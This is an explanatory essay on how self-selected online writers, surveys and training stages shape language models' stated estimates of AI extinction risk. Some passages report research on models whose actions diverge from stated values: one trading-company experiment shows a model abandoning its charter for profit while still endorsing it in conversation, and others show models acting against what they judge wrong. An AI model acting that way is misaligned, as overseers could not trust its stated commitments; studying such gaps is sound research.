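# How self-selected voices on the web shape language models' stated views on AI risk

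## What it means for a language model to state a view on AI risk

When a user asks a chatbot how likely AI is to cause human extinction, a typical answer is "about 10%". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that as the median answer from 241 models.

Chatbots run on language models, programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it. The user's question is about what researchers call existential risk from AI, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Neither has happened, so a model has no past cases from which to estimate a rate. It can reason about the question, but it learns from what people have written, and its developer then changes how it answers.

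The few people who write about the future of AI are self-selected, meaning they chose to write about it, so their views can differ from those of the wider population. They may be more or less alarmed about AI than other people, or alarmed about different things.

A model can state a view on AI risk without giving a number. In *How AI thinks it might end humans*, the newsletter writer Cribb (2026) asked ChatGPT how AI could make humans extinct. ChatGPT replied that extinction is a possible risk but not inevitable, and that experts disagree about how likely it is. This view came out of training, just as a numerical estimate would.

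### How training could produce the answer

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a collection of text called a corpus. Most companies keep their corpora private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the data it used at every stage of training a family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). It pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 76.1% of the pretraining mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

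A base model, meaning one that has not yet had post-training, has no single opinion about anything. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting how a web forum discussion continues requires simulating the people in it, including their goals and dispositions. If a base model is given the opening of a post by someone terrified of AI, it is likely to continue with a high estimate of the risk, while the opening of a column mocking such fears would favour a low one. Pretraining therefore supplies the possible answers: the numbers people have offered, the arguments for them, the published polls, and the kinds of speaker who tend to give each answer.

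Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage that continues text prediction on selected or synthetic documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth as many as its pretraining. More than half of them were synthetic, and most of those were mathematics, code, and questions with answers. This mix probably has little effect on a model's views on extinction. But developers can also use midtraining to train a model on documents about the values an AI should have, which *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) calls alignment midtraining. They could likewise include documents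 arguing that AI risk is high, or that it is low.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Olmo 3's developers first trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that score well. Marks and his co-authors think post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

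If they are right, a developer could change a model's answer about extinction without writing any training examples on the subject. They cite a case in which training a model to use archaic bird names also led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if the speaker lived in the nineteenth century. Likewise, training a model to be a careful, well-read assistant might favour the answer such a person would give, which could well be a figure from an expert poll. Post-training can also determine whether the model gives a number or describes how experts disagree.

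Kauk suspects that the 10% figure reflects both the training text, including published polls, and the developers' choices in post-training. Kauk inferred this from the answers of finished models and did not trace the figure through the stages of training. The models had no web access during the study, so they could not have looked the number up, as a chatbot with a search tool could.

### Stated views, beliefs and tendencies to act

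A stated view is a model's answer when asked for an opinion or estimate, whether or not the model believes it. Kauk is similarly cautious, writing that "model outputs are not beliefs".

Whether a language model has beliefs depends on what "belief" means. According to one philosophical school, a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it holds the belief and is rational. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player has a hidden role, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. The models answered 16 questions about each case, some with a probability and others with a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

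They then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision the model of behaviour was

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + b · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The constants α and b are fitted separately for each question. When b is positive, a higher z makes "yes" more likely, and "yes" becomes more likely than "no" once logit(z) exceeds −α/b. For the most capable models, a single z could account for both probability answers and decisions, which would not be possible if the answers were unconnected. The z inferred from either kind of answer predicted the other, with 60–90% of the variance explained. The probabilities these models stated in words were fairly good measures of z. Weaker models did much worse.

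This is a reason to take the 10% as more than noise, but it does not carry over directly to AI risk. None of the domains concerned AI, and each offered hundreds of comparable cases with known outcomes, whereas human extinction is a single case with no outcome yet. Nobody has shown, either, that the risk a model states predicts its decisions where that risk should affect them.

Other researchers look for belief inside the network. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and score a statement as true or false. They then had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters speak as historical figures. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers made the model adopt the figure's identity almost every time. Yet false claims that the figure would have accepted moved only 0.05 on a scale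 from 0, the average false statement, to 1, the average true one. A deeper method, which trains the model on a written description of the character, moved them 0.12. The paper acknowledges that the probes may pick up something other than belief, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text. Still, training can change what a model says much more than it changes whatever the probes measure. A developer who trained a chatbot to answer "2%" instead of "10%" would not know from the new answer alone whether the training had changed more than what the chatbot says.

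A model can also state a view without tending to act on it. Baines and colleagues built a fictional trading company in which a model assigns crews, either by the rules of a charter or by price. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the charter and the lowest price pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the procedure with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%. The two models endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so talking to them would not have revealed this difference.

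Smaller contradictions turn up as well. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes models that call an action wrong as observers and take it when they are the agent. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model walk through a text maze, and in a few failures it correctly reported a wall in its chosen direction and walked into the wall anyway. They measure the gap as

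R = max over a′ of E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)],

where a is the move the model made, a′ ranges over the moves it could have made, g is the value the model seems to place on where a move leads, and E averages over where the model seems to think it is. R is zero when the model makes the best move by its own lights. On average it fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. These are rough figures, since the estimate of g predicted only 45.2% of unseen moves even after reasoning, and guessing among four directions would get 25%.

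*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) deals with the problem for tasks by making models carry out the ones they choose, so that a choice has consequences, but views on extinction can't be tested this way.

There is also little reason to treat the 10% as inside information about what AI will do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve model configurations to predict their own behaviour across nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The predictions barely tracked the behaviour, with a correlation of 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Forecasting humanity's fate is a different task, but a model that cannot predict its own errors has a weak claim to special knowledge of it.

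A model's stated view on AI risk still matters because users see it, and it can persuade them whether or not it reflects anything like a belief in the model.

### Forecasts, priorities and policy preferences

"What do you think about AI risk?" can be a request for a forecast (how likely is extinction?), a priority (what worries you most?) or a policy preference (should development slow down?). An answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may oppose slowing down because rivals would carry on regardless, while someone who puts it at 1% may want to slow down at once because even that chance amounts to a large number of expected deaths.

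Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or higher. More than half thought that each of six scenarios, including the spread of false information and worsening inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents disagreed on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

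A question about priorities can leave a very different impression. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers in mid-2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, against 10.6% for malicious use. Another 4% named alignment and control, a separate category that overlaps with existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues think that requests for probabilities hide the uncertainty and variety of researchers' opinions, and they may be right. Their result is still compatible with the forecasts, because a researcher can consider a catastrophe possible and worry more about a harm that is already happening.

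The simple question closest to policy is whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of US adults chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. These answers still aren't policy preferences, since a person can think AI is advancing too quickly and also distrust any law that would slow it.

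How much a model needs to represent the public depends on which of these a user is asking for. A forecast is judged by whether it is accurate. The chance of extinction does not rise because more people expect it, and a model that reproduced the public's average guess would repeat its errors. Grace and colleagues warn against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, too. Self-selection matters for forecasts because it may introduce error, though it could improve accuracy if the people who write about AI are the ones who have studied it.

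The case for representation is much stronger for policy preferences. Whether to accept some risk in return for, say, faster medical research depends on how people weigh losses against gains. Technical knowledge can't settle that, and everyone who has to live with the result has a claim to be heard. If a model's answer follows the views of the people who write most, those people have more influence than others on every user who asks. Priorities fall somewhere in between because they rest partly on forecasts and partly on what a person stands to lose. A translator and a chip designer may rank the same dangers differently without either being mistaken.

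### From a person's opinion to a model's answer

Suppose a nurse thinks AI is moving too fast but never writes about it. That opinion can reach a language model only second-hand, for instance through a news story about a survey the nurse took part in. A neighbour with the opposite opinion writes forty blog posts. The two count equally in a survey, but in a collection of text the neighbour counts forty times and the nurse hardly at all. If their opinions were swapped, the text would tilt the other way, so knowing that writers are self-selected isn't enough to tell which view is overrepresented.

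Crawlers then collect the posts but miss some pages, and developers discard most of what the crawlers find. Ettinger and colleagues kept only English text, so they would have discarded forty posts in Polish. Developers pretrain the model on the remaining text, and it may or may not absorb opinions in proportion to how often they occur. Midtraining and post-training change the result again. Finally, the user's wording determines whether the model produces a forecast, a priority or a policy preference.

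Each of these steps can raise or lower the level of alarm in the answer, and the effect of one step can cancel that of another. Comparing a survey with a model's answer therefore does not show where a difference arose. Agreement is just as hard to interpret. A model might match surveyed researchers because the text it learned from resembles their opinions, or because it learned the survey's published result. Kauk suggests separating these two explanations by withholding published estimates from training and checking whether the model's number stays the same.

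## Who chooses to write about the future of AI

A short formula covers the nurse who never writes, the neighbour with forty blog posts and everyone in between. Divide a population into groups by opinion. For group k, let p_k be its share of the population, s_k the fraction of its members who write publicly about the subject, and v_k the average amount of text each of those writers produces. The group's share of the text is then

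share_k = (p_k · s_k · v_k) / Σ_j (p_j · s_j · v_j),

where the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose 15% of people are alarmed about AI and put the chance of extinction at 40%, 10% are dismissive and put it at zero, and 75% are moderates who put it at 8%. Suppose also that the alarmed and the dismissive are ten times as likely as the moderates to write about AI, and that every writer produces the same amount.

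| Group (invented) | Share of people | Estimate of the risk | Fraction who write | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 15% | 40% | 4% | 46% |
| Dismissive | 10% | 0% | 4% | 31% |
| Moderate | 75% | 8% | 0.4% | 23% |

The moderates make up three quarters of the people but write less than a quarter of the text. The mean estimate is 12% among people and about 20% in the text, while the median is 8% in both.

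The mean rises only because of the numbers in the example. The alarmed are 32 points above the moderates and the dismissive are only 8 points below them, so amplifying both groups equally pulls the mean up. If 1% of the alarmed wrote instead of 4%, the mean in the text would be about 10%, lower than the mean among people. The median would rise to 40% if 4% of the alarmed wrote but each produced twice as much as other writers, because they would then supply 63% of the text.

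More generally, if x is a person's estimate and w = s · v is the average output per member of that person's group,

mean in the text − mean among people = Cov(x, w) / E[w],

where the covariance and the average E are taken over the whole population. If output has nothing to do with opinion, the covariance is zero and the text has roughly the right mean, however few people write it. Evidence that a handful of people write most of the web is therefore not yet evidence that the web is biased. The heavy writers also have to think differently from everyone else.

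### How concentrated writing is

Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million users left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, between 2008 and 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote 50.11% of the comments, and the least active half wrote 14.99%. These figures leave out everyone who read the news without commenting, so they describe only differences in v. Comments on politics were the most concentrated, while those on IT and science were spread more evenly. An article about AI and extinction could fall under politics or under IT and science.

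*The Tip of the Iceberg*, a 2025 review by Oswald, Schulz and colleagues, describes a similar imbalance in political content across platforms and cultures. The imbalance also exists outside social media. AEI, a Washington think tank, cites an older estimate that 1% of users wrote 77% of Wikipedia's entries. Such concentration is not the same as bias, since Wikipedia's rules require writers to keep their own opinions out.

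Readers tend to misjudge how many people wrote what they read. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked people what share of Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guess across three studies was about 41%, but the true figure was 3.1%. Those accounts had written 33.3% of all content on the platform, toxic or not, partly because an account with thousands of comments has more chances to post a toxic one. Participants in the first study guessed the group's share of the content almost correctly, at 38%, but overestimated how many accounts had produced it. Anyone who infers public opinion from the amount of text can make the same mistake.

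Researchers can't learn from posts alone how silent readers differ from people who write. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) therefore recruited people first and then observed who wrote. They placed 520 Reddit users from the United States in six private communities and gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks. Of these users, 331 (64%) wrote at least one comment and 189 wrote none. The writers produced 5,819 comments, an average of about 17 each, and the most active wrote 114. The participation rate is probably much higher than in an ordinary forum, because everyone had signed up for a study of discussion and the researchers paid people in two of the six communities to comment.

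Oswald and colleagues modelled whether a person wrote at all (s) separately from how much each writer wrote (v). People who saw the discussion as toxic, polarised or ill-informed were less likely to write anything, but those who did write tended to post more comments than other writers. Hostility may therefore deter many potential writers and leave mostly those who mind it least. Among those who wrote, men and people with a strong interest in politics also wrote more. The participants were mostly liberal and the discussions mostly civil, so the pattern could differ elsewhere.

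### Whether heavy writers think differently

The best measurements of this are about party politics. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses the American National Election Studies, nationally representative surveys that re-interviewed 7,449 people after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 one. It measures polarisation as the absolute difference between how warmly respondents rated each party. On both Facebook and Twitter/X, people with a larger difference posted about politics more often. Those with mixed feelings posted least, much like the moderates in the invented example.

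Törnberg then applied the formula above to individuals, multiplying each respondent's survey weight by a score for how often that person posted. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of Twitter posts was about 45 percentage points higher than Republican voters' share. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead in posts, although the platform's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. Democrats had kept visiting but posted far less.

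After a swing of about 50 points in four years, even if someone had shown which side of the AI debate wrote more in 2023, the answer might not hold for text from 2026. A corpus that spans both years would mix the two. The election surveys Törnberg used were also about parties, and people with strong feelings about a party need not have strong views on AI. A national survey that asked people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and how often they post about it, would allow the same calculation for AI risk.

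### Why people keep quiet

One explanation for why people don't voice their opinions is the spiral of silence, a theory from the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann. People who believe they are in the minority keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their opinion then looks rarer than it is, so more of the people who hold it keep quiet too.

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, looked for this on Reddit. Their final data consist of 439 responses from 58 people about twelve political communities. For each contentious topic, participants chose the side they agreed with, judged whether most of the community agreed too, and rated how likely they were to post their view. They were likely to post 27.9% of the time when they thought they were in the minority and 47.2% of the time when they thought they were in the majority. More than half of the majority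 opinions would also have gone unposted, so feeling outnumbered accounts for only part of the silence.

If 40% of a forum's members held one view and knew they were outnumbered, their view would make up about 28% of the text, given these posting rates and assuming each writer posted the same amount. This figure is illustrative, since the sample was small and the posts were hypothetical. The effect also varied by topic. On the ethics of drone warfare, people were more willing to share an opinion they thought was unpopular.

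Which opinion on AI people withhold would depend on the forum. Someone who finds talk of extinction absurd might stay quiet among AI safety researchers, while startup founders might not hear from someone frightened by AI. Nobody knows the combined effect across the web. In the Reddit field experiment, however, the writers who saw a larger distance between their own views and the group's posted more. A minority could therefore have fewer writers who each write more, which would partly offset their smaller number.

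The formula also assumes that people write what they think. *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 390 social media users in the United States and interviewed 20 of them. On average, respondents agreed that their public opinions differed from their private ones and that they felt a pull to conform, and 29% said they amplified their views. One interviewee had no strong opinions about Black Lives Matter but had posted strong statements about it because friends expected it. A published estimate of AI risk could likewise be milder or more extreme than its author's private estimate.

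Survey respondents were also less likely to stay silent if they thought more of their contacts agreed with them (odds ratio 0.68) and more likely to stay silent if they had a larger audience (1.21). Technology was one of the six topics, and respondents rated it less polarising than politics. Those who saw it as more polarising were somewhat more willing to post their true opinion about it (rank correlation 0.25). The correlation was weaker for politics (0.16), and Wang and colleagues suggest that many people hold back once a topic becomes very divisive. Growing controversy over AI might at first bring more people into the discussion and later drive some of them out.

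### Who predicts that AI will arrive soon

Self-selection among people who write about AI has been studied much less, and the early work is about when AI will arrive rather than its risks. In 2015 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argued in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to say so in public. One reason it gives is that someone who expects human-level AI within ten years has more cause to worry, and so to write, than someone who expects it in a century. Another is that some people who expect it later never state a prediction. If ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and those who expect it later will leave it out. A reader who collects predictions from the books will therefore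 find only early ones.

People also like to publish opinions they think others don't share, which favours very late dates as well as very early ones.

AI Impacts expected surveys to be less affected by this bias, because answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and people mostly decide to take part before they see the questions. It therefore estimated the bias by comparing surveys with voluntary statements from similar groups. Survey respondents gave dates zero to two decades later than the statements did. AI Impacts called the comparison "rough and non-rigorous" and concluded that public statements were early by less than a decade.

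AI Impacts suspected a larger bias from who enters the field. People who expect fast progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that the median AGI researcher predicted human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. The gap between AI researchers and everyone else was perhaps several decades more, though the samples were small. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of 41 public statements made since 2000. A survey of AI researchers can't remove this bias, because the selection happened before anyone wrote or answered anything. AI Impacts conceded that the experts might expect AI sooner because they knew more about it.

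These analyses are dated because they used predictions made before large language models existed. The closest recent comparison is in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which draws on forecasts from computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. It reports that nearly all of the panel's forecasts are for far less progress than AI company leaders predict when they warn of imminent superintelligence. As in 2015, volunteered claims are earlier than survey answers. But the executives are few and differ from the panel in much more than their willingness to speak, so this comparison can't give a new estimate of publication bias.

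The gap also does not show whether the panel's survey answers or company leaders' public claims are more accurate. The leaders may exaggerate, but they may also know more than most of the panel about systems their companies have not yet released.

People who expect powerful AI soon don't always fear it. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If people who expect powerful AI write more than others, the web could overrepresent both warnings and enthusiasm.

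Selection into particular jobs may make the views people write about AI differ from public opinion. In a discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the commenter titotal argued that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Titotal added that those who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on "existential security". Text from the safety field would then lean towards high estimates of the risk. AI companies may attract people who are less worried, since someone convinced that AI will kill everyone has a reason not to help build it, though some people join to make it safer. Experts in general are also more optimistic than the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of experts expected AI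 to have a positive impact over the next 20 years, against 42.0% of the public. If experts write more than others, the text would be more optimistic than public opinion.

### What people gain or lose by speaking

Oswald and colleagues describe the economist Timur Kuran's theory that speakers weigh their material interest in an issue, the effect on their reputation, and their need to say what they really believe. All three could affect who writes about AI.

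The field experiment tested the effect of pay by giving participants in two communities $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment. Participation became more equal, though most of the imbalance remained. Outside experiments, pay probably has the opposite effect, because it goes to a few people whose job is to write. An advocacy group that employs writers raises v for its own side, whether it campaigns for a pause in AI development or against regulation, but few organisations pay anyone to argue for an intermediate risk estimate such as 8%.

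Company leaders have interests that could push their statements either way. Predictions of superhuman AI can attract investors and staff, and a warning about extinction implies that the product is powerful, but the same warning may invite unwanted regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism when people with a financial or political stake in a technology assess its risks. They also think researchers' varied opinions are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). They may be right, but they measured only researchers' opinions, so their claim about the public debate rests on their own judgement.

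Employment can also keep people quiet. O'Donovan and colleagues expect the public to hear less from researchers as more of them join companies with an interest in secrecy. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The web would therefore lose some reassuring voices if employers silenced all their researchers equally, but worried ones if they silenced only their critics.

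Some people consider their reputation when deciding what to post. Of the 390 people Wang and colleagues surveyed, 59 mentioned wanting to be accepted when they explained what they did or didn't post, 27 mentioned avoiding conflict, and only nine mentioned their careers. One respondent, who mainly used LinkedIn, feared that sharing personal opinions there could put off future employers. A researcher might worry that talk of extinction sounds like science fiction or, in a different workplace, that dismissing it sounds reckless.

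People choose whether to answer surveys, too. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to a survey of AI researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Mitchell speculated that such surveys attract people with fewer emails to answer or a strong wish to be heard. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers and reported a response rate of 7.6%. They assume that some self-selection affected their results. The formula therefore applies to surveys, with s as the fraction of each group who respond and v the same for everyone, because each respondent counts once.

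## How surveyed opinion on AI risk differs from public text

The survey-web gap is the difference between the opinions people give when a researcher asks them and the opinions that appear in public text. It is hard to measure for AI risk because pollsters ask about probabilities, worries or policies, while people who write or speak in public answer whatever question interests them or their interviewer. A survey and a podcast may therefore differ because the questions were different, even if the people hold similar opinions.

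### How likely researchers think extinction is

The most detailed probabilities come from a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The survey asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% and the mean was 9%.

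Each respondent also answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half of answers | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points | 47% |
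| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points | 41% |

Extinction through loss of control is only one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median estimate is twice as high. The answers differ less than the medians do, because the share of respondents who gave 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a few different answers can move the median from one to the other.

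The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. A journalist could accurately report researchers' estimate of the risk as one in twenty (the median) or about one in six (the mean), giving readers very different impressions.

Researchers' answers to the question about long-run outcomes varied widely. Based on the shares Grace and colleagues report, about 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome less than a 5% chance, 20% gave it 5% to just under 10%, 28% gave it 10% to just under 25%, and 10% gave it 25% or more. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

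Grace and colleagues cite two other expert surveys that produced lower numbers. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median machine learning researcher gave the "extremely bad" outcome a 2% chance. In a 2022 forecasting project by Karger and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The 2022 question had a deadline and left out permanent disempowerment, so it should get lower answers than the broadest question in the 2023 survey.

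Karger and colleagues also found that college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave much lower numbers. AI researchers' estimates may vary less because they are used to working with probabilities. Still, comparing the public's probability with the one in web text would mean little unless both came from the same wording.

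### Why only 3% name extinction as their main worry

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3% of researchers (3.4% before rounding) named existential risk as their main worry, which is consistent with the median estimate of 5%. Suppose 100 researchers all put the probability of extinction at 5% and rank it as their second biggest worry about AI, after misinformation. Their median estimate is 5%, but none of them names extinction as the main worry. If they stopped worrying about misinformation, all 100 would name extinction without having changed their estimates.

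In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues also asked about the danger that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

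The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They read 3,718 replies and gave each up to three labels from a list of about 50. Adding the labels for alignment and control and for disempowerment (1.0%) raises the share to at most 8.4%, because some replies may carry more than one of these labels. That is not far below malicious use, the most common label at 10.6%. But merging related labels consistently would also combine malicious use with misuse, for a total of up to 20.5%. With or without merging, more researchers named concerns about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping human control.

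This is still puzzling, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and anyone who ranked worries by expected deaths would probably not put misinformation first. Perhaps few people rank their worries that way, or many researchers consider extinction too remote to worry about now. Some may have entered 5% because they had to give a number and had no better one.

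In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. This counts against the explanation that the 5% was only a placeholder, because careful thought might then be expected to lower the number. But some respondents may have thought more about the subject because they were already worried.

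### What the public fears

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*). In the same article, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one.

The 73% figure measures how concerned people are, not how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can be very concerned, as most people would be about a 1% chance of their house burning down this year. The pollster also raised the topic of human survival, while people who choose their own words mostly talk about other things.

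*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 330 US adults, who wrote down their fears and hopes about AI. The most common theme was job loss, with 144 mentions, while misinformation had 55. Extinction was not among the top five. On average, participants were slightly more hopeful than fearful, at 0.8 on a scale from −10 to 10.

The public's answers, like researchers' answers, depend on the type of question. Most of the large apparent gap between the 73% of Americans and the 3% of researchers could come from this difference, because the Americans were asked whether a danger concerned them and the researchers were asked which danger concerned them most.

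O'Donovan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by asking researchers questions that Britain's Office for National Statistics had put to the UK public in 2023. Among the public, 28% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Among researchers, the figures were 9% and less than 1%. The harms both groups picked most often were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers worked in 92 countries, but those based in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest. On this evidence, the public expects less good from AI than researchers do, but largely the same harms.

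### Speakers whom editors and hosts choose

Many of the best-known public speakers on AI chose to speak, but an editor, reporter or podcast host also had to pick them. This can favour different people from those who decide on their own to write blog posts, such as people who would balance an editor's list or give a host a lively argument.

Moreira and colleagues compared the 330 adults in their study with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. More than sixty reporters and editors drew up the list from a few hundred candidates. It included 43 founders, co-founders and chief executives, and 11% of its members were billionaires. *Time* interviewed the people on the list and chose which of their words to print, and Moreira and colleagues extracted hopes and fears from the published interviews.

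Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control, while the people on the list stress regulation. Their evidence is mixed, because lost jobs were the leading theme in both groups. The public's concern about control is clearest in a separate exercise, where participants saw pairs of statements and chose the one they would wish, ten years from now, society had spent money on. Of the 40 statements, "Avoid letting AI operate without human oversight" ranked third and "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" ranked sixth.

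However, all 40 statements came from the interviews with the people on the list, so at least some of those people had talked about control and extinction too. The public also seems to have cared about regulation, since participants ranked "Set clear objectives and strict guardrails for AI" fourth and the fear that strict regulations would slow AI down last. Participants had read some of the listed people's opinions just before choosing, which may have influenced their choices. Moreira and colleagues suggest that influential people talk about regulation to draw attention away from making money, but published interviews can't establish a motive.

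A podcast gives a longer record. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to extract the conclusions that guests reached about AI's risks and impacts, and to label each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. These are the results for the three topics they examined most closely:

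| Topic | Conclusions | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 209 | 87 (42%) | 106 (51%) | 16 (8%) |
| Jobs | 120 | 66 (55%) | 36 (30%) | 18 (15%) |
| Human relationships | 98 | 36 (37%) | 29 (30%) | 33 (34%) |

These are counts of conclusions, not people, so a guest who argued for three pessimistic conclusions counts three times. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Fridman chose the guests and could steer them towards or away from extinction, so the 51% describes what listeners heard. A host with different tastes could have produced a different figure from the same pool of experts.

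Across all the podcast's topics, arguments for pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises on average than arguments for optimistic ones (5.85 versus 5.47). A corpus built from the transcripts might therefore contain a little more pessimistic text than one would expect from counting conclusions.

Reporters also collect personal estimates, which people in the field call "p(doom)", for probability of doom. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told BBC radio in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center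 for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter.

All three estimates are above the 5% that the median researcher gave in 2023, but they concern different outcomes over different periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. They are also a poor sample of prominent people's views. Reporters ask people who are already famous, striking numbers get repeated more than dull ones, and people who think the question can't be answered with a number are left out.

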